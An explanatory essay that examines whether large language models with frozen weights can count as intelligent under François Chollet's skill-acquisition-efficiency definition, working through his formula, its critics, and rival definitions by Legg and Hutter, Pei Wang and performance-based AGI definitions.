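# Intelligence as Skill-Acquisition Efficiency, and Whether Models with Frozen Weights Can Have It

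## The argument that a model which has stopped learning cannot be intelligent

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. On this definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it turns limited knowledge and experience into new skills, regardless of how much it can already do. The definition underlies the ARC tests, a series of puzzles meant for both people and machines.

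The definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency also supplies the first premise of an argument about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model, freezes its weights and releases it. Proponents argue that the model learns nothing after that, and that because intelligence is a matter of learning, the model is not intelligent and adding more skills would not make it so. Some also predict that no such model will ever do most of the work that people do.

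### Two old ideas of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses two definitions of AI to contrast two ideas of intelligence that have coexisted throughout the field's history. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in 1968 that AI is the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI, paraphrased Minsky's contemporary John McCarthy as saying that AI makes machines do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". McCarthy himself thought that better knowledge bases were the way to achieve generality, which sounds closer to Minsky's view than the paraphrase does.

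The two definitions lead to different research. Someone who follows Minsky picks a task, builds a machine for it and measures how well the machine performs. Early researchers took this approach, hoping to write down human skills as rules and human knowledge as databases, and until the mid-1980s AI textbooks often left out learning. For someone who follows the McCarthy paraphrase, preparing the machine for the task invalidates the test, because the machine has to handle something nobody prepared it for.

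Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and skill already acquired, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with the unfamiliar. *what if llms are mostly crystallized intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that training gives language models a great deal of crystallized intelligence but leaves their fluid intelligence weak by human standards. The essay also describes the two as continuous and calls the evidence about the models' fluid intelligence unclear.

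### Chess, and skill that one can buy

Chess showed that a machine can be skilled at a task without being able to learn new ones. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed search, planning, memory and several kinds of learning as what people need to play the game. Many researchers assumed that a machine good enough to beat the best players would need all of these too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's top player, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves with knowledge of the game that its engineers had built in. The engineers had learned how to make a chess machine, but neither that knowledge nor the machine carried over to anything except similar board games.

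Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill, either with built-in knowledge, as IBM did, or with training data. He illustrates the second with a very simple learner, a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action. Given a new situation, it returns the action stored for the most similar old one. Its ability to generalize never grows, because that depends entirely on the rule for deciding what counts as similar. But with unlimited examples of play, the table will eventually cover the game densely enough to play it well.

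His real-life example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

We take a strong human chess player to be intelligent because we know how people acquire the skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would have served for many other things. That inference fails for a machine, which may have acquired its skill in a different way. Chollet uses this point to answer an old complaint that whenever a machine masters something, critics announce that it never required thinking. The writer Pamela McCorduck called this the "AI effect". In his view, the complaint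 confuses a process with its product. He argues that the intelligence behind a chess program belonged to the people who wrote it, and that the program itself is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

This argument shows that skill at a task does not prove a machine is intelligent, but it does not show that a skilled machine lacks intelligence. It is also strongest where the developers knew the task in advance, as they did with chess and Dota 2. When a model copes with a request nobody foresaw, it is much less clear that built-in knowledge and training data alone explain its success. In 2019 Chollet put the neural networks of the day in the same class as lookup tables, but he allowed that later methods derived from them might generalize more strongly. He asked anyone who claimed this to measure it, controlling for built-in knowledge and data.

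### What "frozen" means

An LLM is a very large network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights start out random. In training, a program has the network predict the next word over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Whatever the network retains from the text is stored in the weights. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of data, such as people's ratings of the model's answers, to make the model behave as they want.

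Inference is the use of a model after training. The network computes a reply to a user's request without changing its weights. The request, the reply so far and any attached documents sit in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, puts the capacity of one older Google model's window at about 25 novels. Once text drops out of the window, the network retains nothing from it.

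A frozen model is a trained network whose weights stay fixed while people use it. Praise from a user does not change them. When Claude seems to remember somebody, it is looking up notes in a separate database, according to an explainer in Transformer, which compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Engineers use the word "harness" for the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The harness can change a lot from one day to the next while the model stays the same.

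Freezing was still the normal practice in October 2026, when Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* pointed out that nothing a released model reads becomes part of the model. Developers freeze models because, if a model updated on every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget much of its original training. So "frozen" describes how people deploy a network, and the same network was still learning a month earlier. Freezing is also a matter of degree. *SoftModel* (2026), a paper on networks that grow new structure while in use, argues that ordinary models have a fixed layout as well as fixed weights, and that later training can only adjust the weights within that layout.

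### Four things that pass for learning

A good part of the dispute about frozen models comes from the word "learning", which covers at least four different things.

One meaning of learning is a change in the weights, which is a fact about the mechanism and does not by itself imply anything about skill. Training a network on something new can wipe out what it knew before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, so a change in the weights can leave a system worse off. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and the means to test itself, but barred it from any ordinary training. The model wrote changes to its weights directly, and its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The task, however, was to reduce the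 number of answers lost to a recurring failure. In one case, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing a fault, which is useful but not clearly a new skill in mathematics.

Adaptation within a task means getting better at it during a single encounter, as when a person plays the third round of an unfamiliar game better than the first. This definition does not require weights to change. A frozen model might improve by using the record of earlier rounds in its context window, but testing is needed to find out whether it does.

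Accumulation across tasks means keeping what one learned on earlier tasks and building on it in later ones. It makes an employee more useful after six months than in the first week. Dwarkesh Patel, who by his estimate spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his interview show, wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast blog in June 2025 that the models do not get better over time as a person would. Researchers call accumulation continual learning when it goes on for a long time without loss of earlier abilities. Weights are the obvious place to store the gains, but not the only one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) is about agents that learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen.

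Continual learning also doesn't guarantee efficiency, which is the amount of new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A machine could update its weights every night and forget nothing, yet need ten thousand examples where a person needs three. It would be a continual learner, but not a very intelligent one by Chollet's definition. OpenAI Five was also inefficient, even though it updated its weights throughout those 45,000 years of play.

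Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, whereas Patel's complaint is about accumulation, and "frozen" describes a model's weights. An argument that uses Chollet's definition to judge frozen models therefore has to show how fixed weights affect the efficiency of skill acquisition.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills.
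2. A frozen model acquires no new skills.
3. So a frozen model is not intelligent.
4. Only a system that is intelligent in this sense could match people across most work.
5. So no frozen model could match people across most work.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, because a system that acquires no skill has no skill-acquisition efficiency. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4.

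The argument is valid only if "acquiring a skill" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If it means changing one's weights, step 2 is true by definition, but step 1 is no longer Chollet's definition, which does not mention weights. If it means coming to perform a new task well by any means, step 1 is still Chollet's definition, and step 2 becomes a claim about what frozen models do, which experiments could refute.

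Chollet also insists that general intelligence is a spectrum, not something a system either has or lacks. Step 3 therefore has to mean that a frozen model has none at all, which requires step 2 to hold without exception. One frozen model that acquired one new skill would refute it. One could still make the weaker argument that frozen models have little intelligence and will fall short at work that demands more.

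Few people hold all three premises in this bare form. Chollet supplied step 1, but he said he was offering a useful definition, not the "one true" definition. In later remarks reported by The Decoder, he compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. He also contrasts models that stay static at inference with systems that modify their own state to suit an unfamiliar problem. He includes constructing chains of reasoning among the ways to do this, and that need not change the weights, so it seems unlikely that he would accept step 2 for every model with fixed weights.

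Other works come closer to this argument. Transformer treats learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) discusses in-context learning, which is improvement at a task from examples or feedback in the model's input, and calls the "learning" in that phrase a misnomer if learning requires a permanent update of the system. That conclusion depends on defining learning this way.

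On step 4, Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". But in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he grants that the models may start out better than an average person at many tasks, so he does not deny their ability. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, argues that a general AI would learn far more efficiently than LLMs do, and notes that the author's four-month-old will not need to download huge amounts of text from Wikipedia before learning to speak. That argument is about how much data a learner needs, so it would apply equally to a model whose weights were never frozen.

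Step 4 has opponents too. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", which would undercut the step if he is right. Mowshowitz says that LLMs stuck at roughly their current level, with no continual learning, would still have a transformational impact. Even if true, that would not quite undercut the step, because a technology can transform an economy without matching people across most of its jobs.

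The argument may still beg the question, which means that it uses a premise only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept. Its validity does not show this, since the premises of any valid argument, taken together, already contain the conclusion. The test is whether someone with no settled view on frozen models could have grounds for the premises. Such a person might accept step 1 after considering Deep Blue, without thinking about LLMs, and would then learn something from the conclusion about LLMs. If the only reason to accept step 1 were that it excludes frozen models, the argument would beg the question. Step 2 can fail in a different way. If someone simply defines acquiring a skill as changing one's weights, the step is true by stipulation, and people who think that frozen models do acquire new skills have been given no reason to change their minds.

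## Chollet's definition and its formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Priors are the relevant information a system holds before it meets a task, and experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning the task. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC tests, quotes Chollet's definition as the formal version of its own account of general AI. In the second part of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet turns the definition into a formula. The formula is more specific than the verbal definition on some points that matter for frozen models, such as whether a learner has to remember one task when it starts the next.

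### The learner and the program it writes

In Chollet's set-up, a task such as chess produces situations, which in chess are positions on the board. Its scoring function gives each response a score and returns some feedback. The feedback may contain the whole score, part of it or nothing, and it may come late, as when a chess player learns only at the end of the game whether an early move was good. The task also has its own state, which changes with each response.

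The intelligent system is the part that learns. Its state holds everything it currently knows, and a self-update function changes the state based on the latest situation, response and feedback. Another function reads the state and writes a skill program, which is a fixed program that takes in a situation and gives a response. A skill program may also have working memory to carry information from one situation to the next. In Chollet's example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and the finished network for one particular game is a skill program.

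In the training phase, the following steps repeat:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The intelligent system writes a skill program from its current state, without having seen the situation.
3. The skill program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback.
5. The intelligent system updates its state, and so does the task.

When training ends, the intelligent system writes one last skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program handles a new series of situations without the intelligent system, so nothing rewrites it, although its working memory can still change. Skill is the average total score the program would get over infinitely many runs of the evaluation. Whoever sets up the measurement also picks a threshold, θ, above which a program counts as having solved the task.

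Chollet therefore attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) also distinguishes how well a system performs from how efficiently it reached that performance, but treats efficiency as only one dimension of intelligence.

The learner takes no part in the evaluation phase, which Chollet describes as a conceptual device for recording how skilled a system is at one moment. He says it should not be thought of as a school test. People go on learning during an exam, so in his formalism a real exam would count as more training, with blank feedback. Before anyone applies the formula to a frozen language model, then, they have to decide whether the model is the skill program, the intelligent system or some of each.

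### Measuring information by the length of programs

Chollet needs a unit of information to compare what a learner knew at the start with what it had to be taught. He takes one from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The object has to be a string of 0s and 1s, but any program, picture or chess position can be written that way.

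The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs s. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to two million bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). It has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain more or less the whole string.

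Relative complexity, written H(s1|s2), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s1 when given s2 as input. If s1 is the second edition of a textbook and s2 is the first, H(s1) is large, but H(s1|s2) may be little more than the length of a list of corrections. If s2 were a cookbook, it would hardly help, so H(s1|s2) would be about as large as H(s1). Skill programs and intelligent systems are strings too, so we can measure in the same way how much of a good chess program is already present in another program, or in a learner that has never played.

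### Generalization difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet measures everything against one program, the shortest one that reaches the threshold θ in evaluation. Call it Sol, for solution. Call the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training situations TrainSol. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

$$GD = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol})}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

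Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if that program also passes the evaluation, because the task then demands no generalization, and 1 if the program doesn't help at all.

Chollet illustrates this with labeled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest programs that gets both right labels a point "true" if it is greater than zero. This program fails in evaluation on the point −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

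Chollet argues that a system which only ever produces the simplest program that fits its data can do well only on tasks with no generalization difficulty. His reason is that preparing for surprises makes a program longer, and the shortest program that fits the training data leaves out whatever past situations did not require. This contradicts the usual expectation that the simplest rule that fits the data is the best guide to new cases.

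This version of the measure takes no account of what the developers put into the system. A chess program may cope with positions that never came up in its training only because an engineer foresaw them. Chollet therefore adds the system as it stood at the start of training, here IS₀, to what one gets for free:

$$GD_{IS} = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol}, IS_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

He calls this version developer-aware generalization difficulty and uses it in the final measure. The same task can be hard for one system and easy for another that starts with more of the answer.

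The priors of a system are the share of the solution that it holds at the start:

$$P = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

Only information relevant to the task counts toward a system's priors. Having an encyclopedia of botany in memory, for example, hardly raises a system's priors for chess. Language models are trained on texts that cover nearly everything, but the formula includes only the part that helps with the task.

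Experience builds up step by step. At each step of training the system receives some data, which consist of a situation, a response and feedback. The experience at step t is the amount by which these data could shorten the remaining work:

$$E_t = H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_t) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_t, \mathrm{data}_t)$$

IS_t is the system as it stands at that step. Adding up the steps and dividing by the complexity of the solution gives the total:

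$$E = \frac{1}{H(\mathrm{Sol})} \sum_t E_t$$

Noise adds nothing to experience because it contains no information about the solution. Repeating information adds nothing if the system has already learned it, but information the system failed to learn counts again. Chollet imagines two learners taking the same hundred-step course. The fast one learns what it needs in the first ten steps and the slow one needs all hundred, so the formula counts ten steps for the first and a hundred for the second. Because the same information can count more than once, experience can exceed 1, whereas priors and difficulty lie between 0 and 1.

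### The measure itself

Schematically, each task contributes the following to a system's intelligence:

$$\text{expected value of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Written out, with the average over all the tasks in the scope, the measure is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

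T is a task, and θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving it. The weight ω_T represents how much the evaluator values the task, and it also makes scores on different tasks comparable. C is a curriculum, Chollet's word for the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one course of training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to the threshold, and p_C is the probability of each. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

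Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning, which real learners do not have. One student may learn quickly and slow down at 90 percent mastery, while another starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Chollet's formula does not assume a constant rate, since it uses the total information a learner needed to reach a stated level of skill. But the objection does show that which student counts as more intelligent can depend on the level chosen. The first student may score higher at a threshold of 80 percent and the second at a threshold of 99, and the formula does not specify which threshold to use.

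### Two invented learners

Suppose two learners, A and B, reach the same level of skill at the same task. The figures here are invented, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.50 | about 0.05 |

A's priors of 0.2 mean it started with a fifth of the information in the shortest solution. Its experience of 0.4 means training offered it new, relevant information equal to another two fifths of that amount. Its difficulty of 0.3 means that someone with both A's starting state and the shortest program that was perfect in training would still be missing three tenths of the solution. B started with nine tenths of the solution, needed very little training, and had to go only slightly beyond what it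 was given. Since A and B have the same skill and the task has the same value for both, the comparison depends only on the ratios, which make A between nine and ten times as intelligent as B on this task.

Someone who counted only training examples would have ranked B higher, because it needed an eighth of A's experience. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, state the definition more plainly. Of two agents that reach the same proficiency, the more intelligent is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage. This version can't rank A and B, because A needed less knowledge and B needed less experience. The formula can rank them because it measures both in the same unit and adds them together, so a bit of prior knowledge counts as much as a bit of experience. Chollet does not derive this equal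 weighting from anything.

Most of the gap between the learners comes from the difficulty, which is six times as high for A as for B. The sums of priors and experience, 0.6 and 0.95, differ by a factor of only about 1.6. B's difficulty is low because of its priors. A learner that starts with nine tenths of the solution can be missing at most a tenth, so B's difficulty could not have been much above 0.1. Priors therefore lower a system's score in two ways, by raising the denominator and by limiting the difficulty. A system that starts with the whole answer scores zero or very nearly zero on the task, however well it performs.

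The ratio can also be written in bits, because H(Sol) is the denominator of all three quantities and cancels. If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, A's ratio is 300 bits missing divided by 600 bits supplied, and B's is 50 divided by 950. The bits missing and the bits supplied need not add up to 1,000, because Chollet measures difficulty from the shortest program that was perfect in training rather than from what the learner took in.

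### Why nobody can compute the score

No computer program can work out H(s) for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest one that outputs s requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell which is which. File compression gives an upper limit on H(s), since the compressed file and the program that unpacks it together produce s, but we can't tell from this how much shorter the best program would be. The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function can even approximate H to within a fixed margin of error for every string.

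As a result, every actual test of intelligence in Chollet's sense is a proxy. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, a 2022 paper that restates the formula, objects that one would need an oracle to supply the difficulty of each task, and concludes that any practical score is only a lower bound on a system's true intelligence. The paper is right about the oracle, but under Chollet's formula a practical score is not always a lower bound. A tester who overlooks some of what a system already knew will underestimate its priors and overestimate how difficult the tasks are for it, and both errors raise the score.

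Gurevich's main criticism concerns the choice of programming language. H(s) depends on that choice, though Chollet remarks, as textbooks do, that changing the language changes H(s) by at most a constant. Gurevich replies that the constant can be arbitrarily large and can greatly change the ratio of two complexities. For example, if the top of the difficulty fraction is 1 bit and the bottom is 100 bits, the task's difficulty is 0.01, which is near the lowest possible. In a language where every complexity is a million bits larger, the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, which is almost 1, the highest possible.

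A far smaller change can also alter how the two learners compare. If the new language adds 1,000 bits to every complexity, the bits missing rise by 1,000, but the bits supplied stay the same because they are differences between complexities and the constant cancels. A's ratio becomes 1,300 over 600, or about 2.2, and B's becomes 1,050 over 950, or about 1.1, so A is now only about twice as intelligent as B. The order of learners can change too. A third learner with 200 bits missing and 500 supplied scores 0.40 in the old language, below A's 0.50, but 2.4 in the new one, above A.

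Such a language is contrived, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a single language with as little built-in information as possible. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had met both problems earlier with their own measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they acknowledge that they cannot compute its measure of complexity and that changing the reference machine, which plays the part of the language, can change which agent scores higher. They suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity. The same limit would rule out the worst languages for Chollet's formula, though it would not single out one correct language.

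Gurevich also observes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism, and he finds the exercise unconvincing. He doesn't think this weakens the approach much, because in his view it never really rested on algorithmic information theory and can use it as inspiration. That seems fair, since the idea that a head start and extra practice should both count against a learner was clear before it was formalized. However, the formalism cannot give a real system a score that is meaningful on its own.

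Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to build a version that a computer can calculate. Their "g-index" covers systems that receive a task in English, such as searching the web and saving the results to a file, and respond with a program in the form of a diagram of connected boxes. A scoring function measures how much the diagram differs from a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difficulty of a new task depends on how far its correct diagram is from the nearest one in the training set. Plain web searches and web searches saved to a file are about 0.3 apart, while web searches and automatic replies on Telegram are 0.99 apart.

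The g-index relies on choices that Chollet's formula does not specify. Difficulty grows exponentially with distance, so the second of those gaps counts for roughly a thousand times as much as the first. The constants are based on trends in its creators' experiments. Experience is the logarithm of computing power multiplied by training time, not the relevant information a system receives. The g-index also treats priors as a constant, even though its creators' own list of priors includes weights that a network has learned earlier. For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, those weights are most of what Chollet wanted to control for. The g-index shows that a computable stand-in is possible, but a high g-index is weak evidence of a high score on Chollet's original measure.

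### The choice of tasks

As Chollet acknowledges, the formula can't produce a score until someone chooses a scope, meaning a set of tasks and a value for each. To measure human-like intelligence, he would assign high value to tasks that matter in human life and none to tasks that have no part in it. Someone who cared about protein folding could assign different values and rank the same systems differently, and neither person would be wrong.

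Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks that it can learn to the required level. Averaging each system over its own scope would give absurd results. A machine that could learn only noughts and crosses, but learned it from almost no experience, might outscore a person who can learn ten thousand things from a moderate amount of experience. A sensible comparison uses the same list of tasks for both, so the machine gets zero for every task that no curriculum can teach it to the required level. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems that have similar scopes and start from similar priors.

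In practice, the scope is the set of tasks in the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, warns that Chollet's approach risks being too narrow, because a benchmark made from one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. This criticism applies more to the tests than to the formula, which allows any set of tasks. But nobody can compute the formula, so scores have to come from the tests.

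### What "efficiency" leaves out

The denominator of Chollet's formula contains priors and experience but no term for computing power, time or energy, so the formula doesn't measure efficiency in the everyday engineering sense of running fast on few resources. Suppose two systems start with the same priors and find the same solution from the same single example. They get the same score even if one tested a billion candidate programs and the other tested three.

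Chollet lists several other kinds of efficiency that one could add to the formula. These would account for factors such as the computation used by the learner and by the skill programs it writes, the time and energy the learner uses, and the risks it takes while gathering experience. He deliberately left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful thing for AI research to pursue at the time.

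Gurevich wrote his critique as a dialogue with a former student called Quisani, who asks whether "efficiency" in the definition means the human ability to grasp a concept from a few examples. Gurevich answers that it does, but that an efficient system can also adapt to moderate changes without extensive retraining, apply what it learned on earlier tasks to a new one, and use less computing power. This is a reasonable description of what people expect from an efficient learner, but it attributes too much to the formula, which neither rewards savings in computing power nor accounts for what a system learned on earlier tasks.

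Chen makes a related objection, that the definition depends on infinite priors, infinite training data and infinite computing time. The objection is wrong about priors and data, because Chollet's formula counts both against a system, and an infinite supply of either would drive its score towards zero. The objection is stronger on computing time. Algorithmic complexity does not depend on how long a program runs, so the formula would not penalize a learner for needing a million years to think about each example.

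### A blank state for every task

Chollet assumes, "for the sake of simplification", that an intelligent system's state does not carry over from one task to the next. The system starts each task with only its built-in priors, learns the task, and writes a final skill program for it.

The formula as written therefore measures learning within each task and then averages over the tasks. It does not require learning to accumulate across tasks. A system that picks up every new game after three rounds and forgets it completely before the next could score higher than a person who needs thirty rounds and remembers every game for life. The person's memory would not raise their score, because the measurement also resets it before each game.

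Chollet does not present the reset as part of intelligence. He says that one could readily extend the set-up to lifelong learning, which would bring it closer to animals and people, who learn continuously across overlapping tasks. He does not write out the extended formula. If a system kept what it learned from the first task, that knowledge would be part of its starting state for the second, and the existing definitions would count it as priors, which lower the score. A system that built up useful knowledge would therefore score lower with each related task, unless the new formula treated knowledge the system had gained for itself differently from knowledge its developers had supplied.

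The 2019 formula resets every system before every task, so it does not penalize a system for failing to accumulate skill from one task to the next. Patel complains that models do not improve over months of work, as an employee would. He may be right, and this may matter a great deal for their usefulness, but it does not show that frozen models lack intelligence in Chollet's sense. Showing that would require evidence that a frozen model gains no skill within a task.

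## Other definitions of intelligence and what they say of systems that do not learn

The argument against frozen models starts from Chollet's definition, so anyone who prefers a different definition can reject its first premise. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the best-known definitions partly by whether they require a system to be able to learn tasks or only to do them. That division is too coarse for frozen models. One definition measures only performance, but a system can hardly do well on it without learning. Most definitions that require learning don't specify where a system must store what it learns.

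### A fixed rule that learns

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter condensed a collection of psychologists' definitions into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game or a maze. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then takes an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. It isn't told the rules, so it has to work them out from what happens.

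The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Chollet writes this kind of quantity as H. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

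Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on a test. Under their weights, agents that expect simple patterns score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights would change how agents rank, but not whether a frozen model can be an agent.

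Formally, an agent is a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The agent can learn even though this function never changes, as Legg and Hutter's example of a coin game shows. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins by guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, but with biased coins it may be 0 or 2. Suppose the agent always guesses whichever number has come up most often so far. Its rule never changes, but its guesses improve because the record gets longer.

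A frozen language model has the same form. Its weights define a fixed function from the text in its context to probabilities for what comes next, and that text can include a record of earlier rounds. The formula depends only on reward, so a network that updates its weights after every round gets the same score as a frozen one that rereads the transcript and makes the same choices. However, an agent's history can grow forever, while a context window is finite. *Universal Intelligence* describes an environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time. An agent that looks only at the current observation misses this pattern, but one that also takes its last two actions into account finds it, and agents with longer memories generally score higher. A short window therefore lowers a frozen model's universal intelligence but doesn't disqualify it.

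A system that makes no use of its history scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess adds almost nothing to the sum because it takes a long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and picks the best one 90 percent of the time. So in practice a high score requires learning, although the formula has no term for it.

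Speed of learning also matters indirectly. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, and the second overtakes it only after round 640. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter. In Legg and Hutter's definition, that varies by environment, but each environment's rewards must eventually shrink to keep their total from exceeding 1.

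Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalize an agent for prior knowledge. This is odd, because they write that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, yet their formula gives full credit to an agent that does so. A language model therefore keeps the whole benefit of its training, which Chollet's formula would count against it. Training alone is not enough, however, because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in and has to find out from the history.

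So a frozen model can have universal intelligence, but this doesn't establish how much it has. Nobody can compute either this score or Chollet's exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that turning the universal measure into a practical test is not straightforward.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and too little time

AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment before each action, has the highest possible universal intelligence, but no real machine could run it. The AI researcher Pei Wang instead defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has limited processing capacity, and that tasks can arrive at any moment, with a deadline, and concern things its past has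 not prepared it for. AIXI does not meet this definition, because it never runs short of computing power. Neither does a program that applies a known method and has all the time it needs, however hard the problem.

Wang's definition of intelligence includes learning. But he doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet does, by dividing what a system gained by what it was given, so a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and adapts slowly still counts as adapting.

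Whether a frozen model satisfies the definition depends on what one counts as the system. The network alone does not adapt during use, but the system made up of the network, its context and its notes does respond differently depending on what has happened, and it works with limited space and incomplete knowledge. One could object that a model that loses everything when a conversation ends has hardly adapted to its environment. That objection is weaker if the model keeps notes between conversations and uses them well.

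### Definitions by performance

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly human breadth, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention learning, so a frozen model that was autonomous enough and outperformed people at most such work would be AGI. Learning matters only where the work requires it. If most valuable jobs require remembering last month's decisions and building on them, a model that can't do this will not qualify.

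*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace a worker simply because it is cheaper, and it can match human thinking on work that nobody pays for. The charter also leaves open how much supervision, cost and time are acceptable.

"Levels of AGI", a paper from Google DeepMind, rates performance and breadth separately. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that it compares a system with people skilled at the task. A "competent" AGI does better than half of them and an "expert" one better than 90 percent. The tasks are non-physical and include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as learning new skills. Learning is therefore one of many abilities the paper considers, and the levels depend on how well a system performs, not on how little data it needed.

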